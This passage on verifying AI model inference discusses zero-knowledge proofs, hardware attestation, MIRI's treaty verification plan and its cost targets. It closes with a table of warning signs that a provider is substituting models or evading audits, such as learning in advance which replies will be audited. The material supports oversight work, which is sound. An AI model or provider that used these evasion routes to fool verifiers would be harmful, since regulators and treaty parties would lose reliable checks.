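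In November 2026 FlashProve proved inference for a model with 400 billion parameters, nine months after Pal and colleagues called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models. The objection that the tools are not ready for use is still strong. Ticong reports that FlashProve's repository describes it as an unmaintained research artifact and that Anthropic has announced no plans to build FlashProve into its commercial services. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that many of the approaches are not yet ready to deploy at scale, and that confidential computing is typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

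Rival states would have a further objection to attestation, since they are unlikely, in MIRI's view, to trust commercial chip makers to resist foreign governments or even the makers' own. MIRI's main plan is therefore to recompute samples on separate machines that each side trusts, with zero-knowledge proofs as "plan B" until they mature. MIRI also expects that, to be politically acceptable, verification must cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Proving 0.1% of the traffic at 72 times the serving cost would meet the 10% target. To meet the 1% target, a provider could prove only about one reply in 7,200, before counting the cost of the other equipment.

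False alarms would also do more damage between states than within one. MIRI warns that an agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a violation, but if they excuse every mismatch as a malfunction, a state can pass off cheating as one. A national regulator has an easier task because it can send an inspector, demand records and fine a company that refuses.

### Warning signs

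| What the checker sees | What it means |
|---|---|
| The commitment comes only from the service she is checking | The proofs may be valid for a model with a false name |
| The proof covers one token or part of the reply | Someone could have changed the rest |
| The attestation report has no entry for the weights | She knows the software but not the model |
| The router reports "verified" but supplies no signature or proof | She has only the router's word |
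| The provider learns which replies she will audit before it answers | It can answer those honestly and substitute the others |
| Proofs are often missing, or missing mainly for one kind of request | The provider may be hiding substitutions, or the prover may have a fault |
| A reply has a valid signature, but its proof fails | The key may have leaked, the attested software may be faulty, or the service may use different arithmetic |
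| The enrolled root has changed, but the evaluator's statement is still the old one | The published test results may not apply to the current model |
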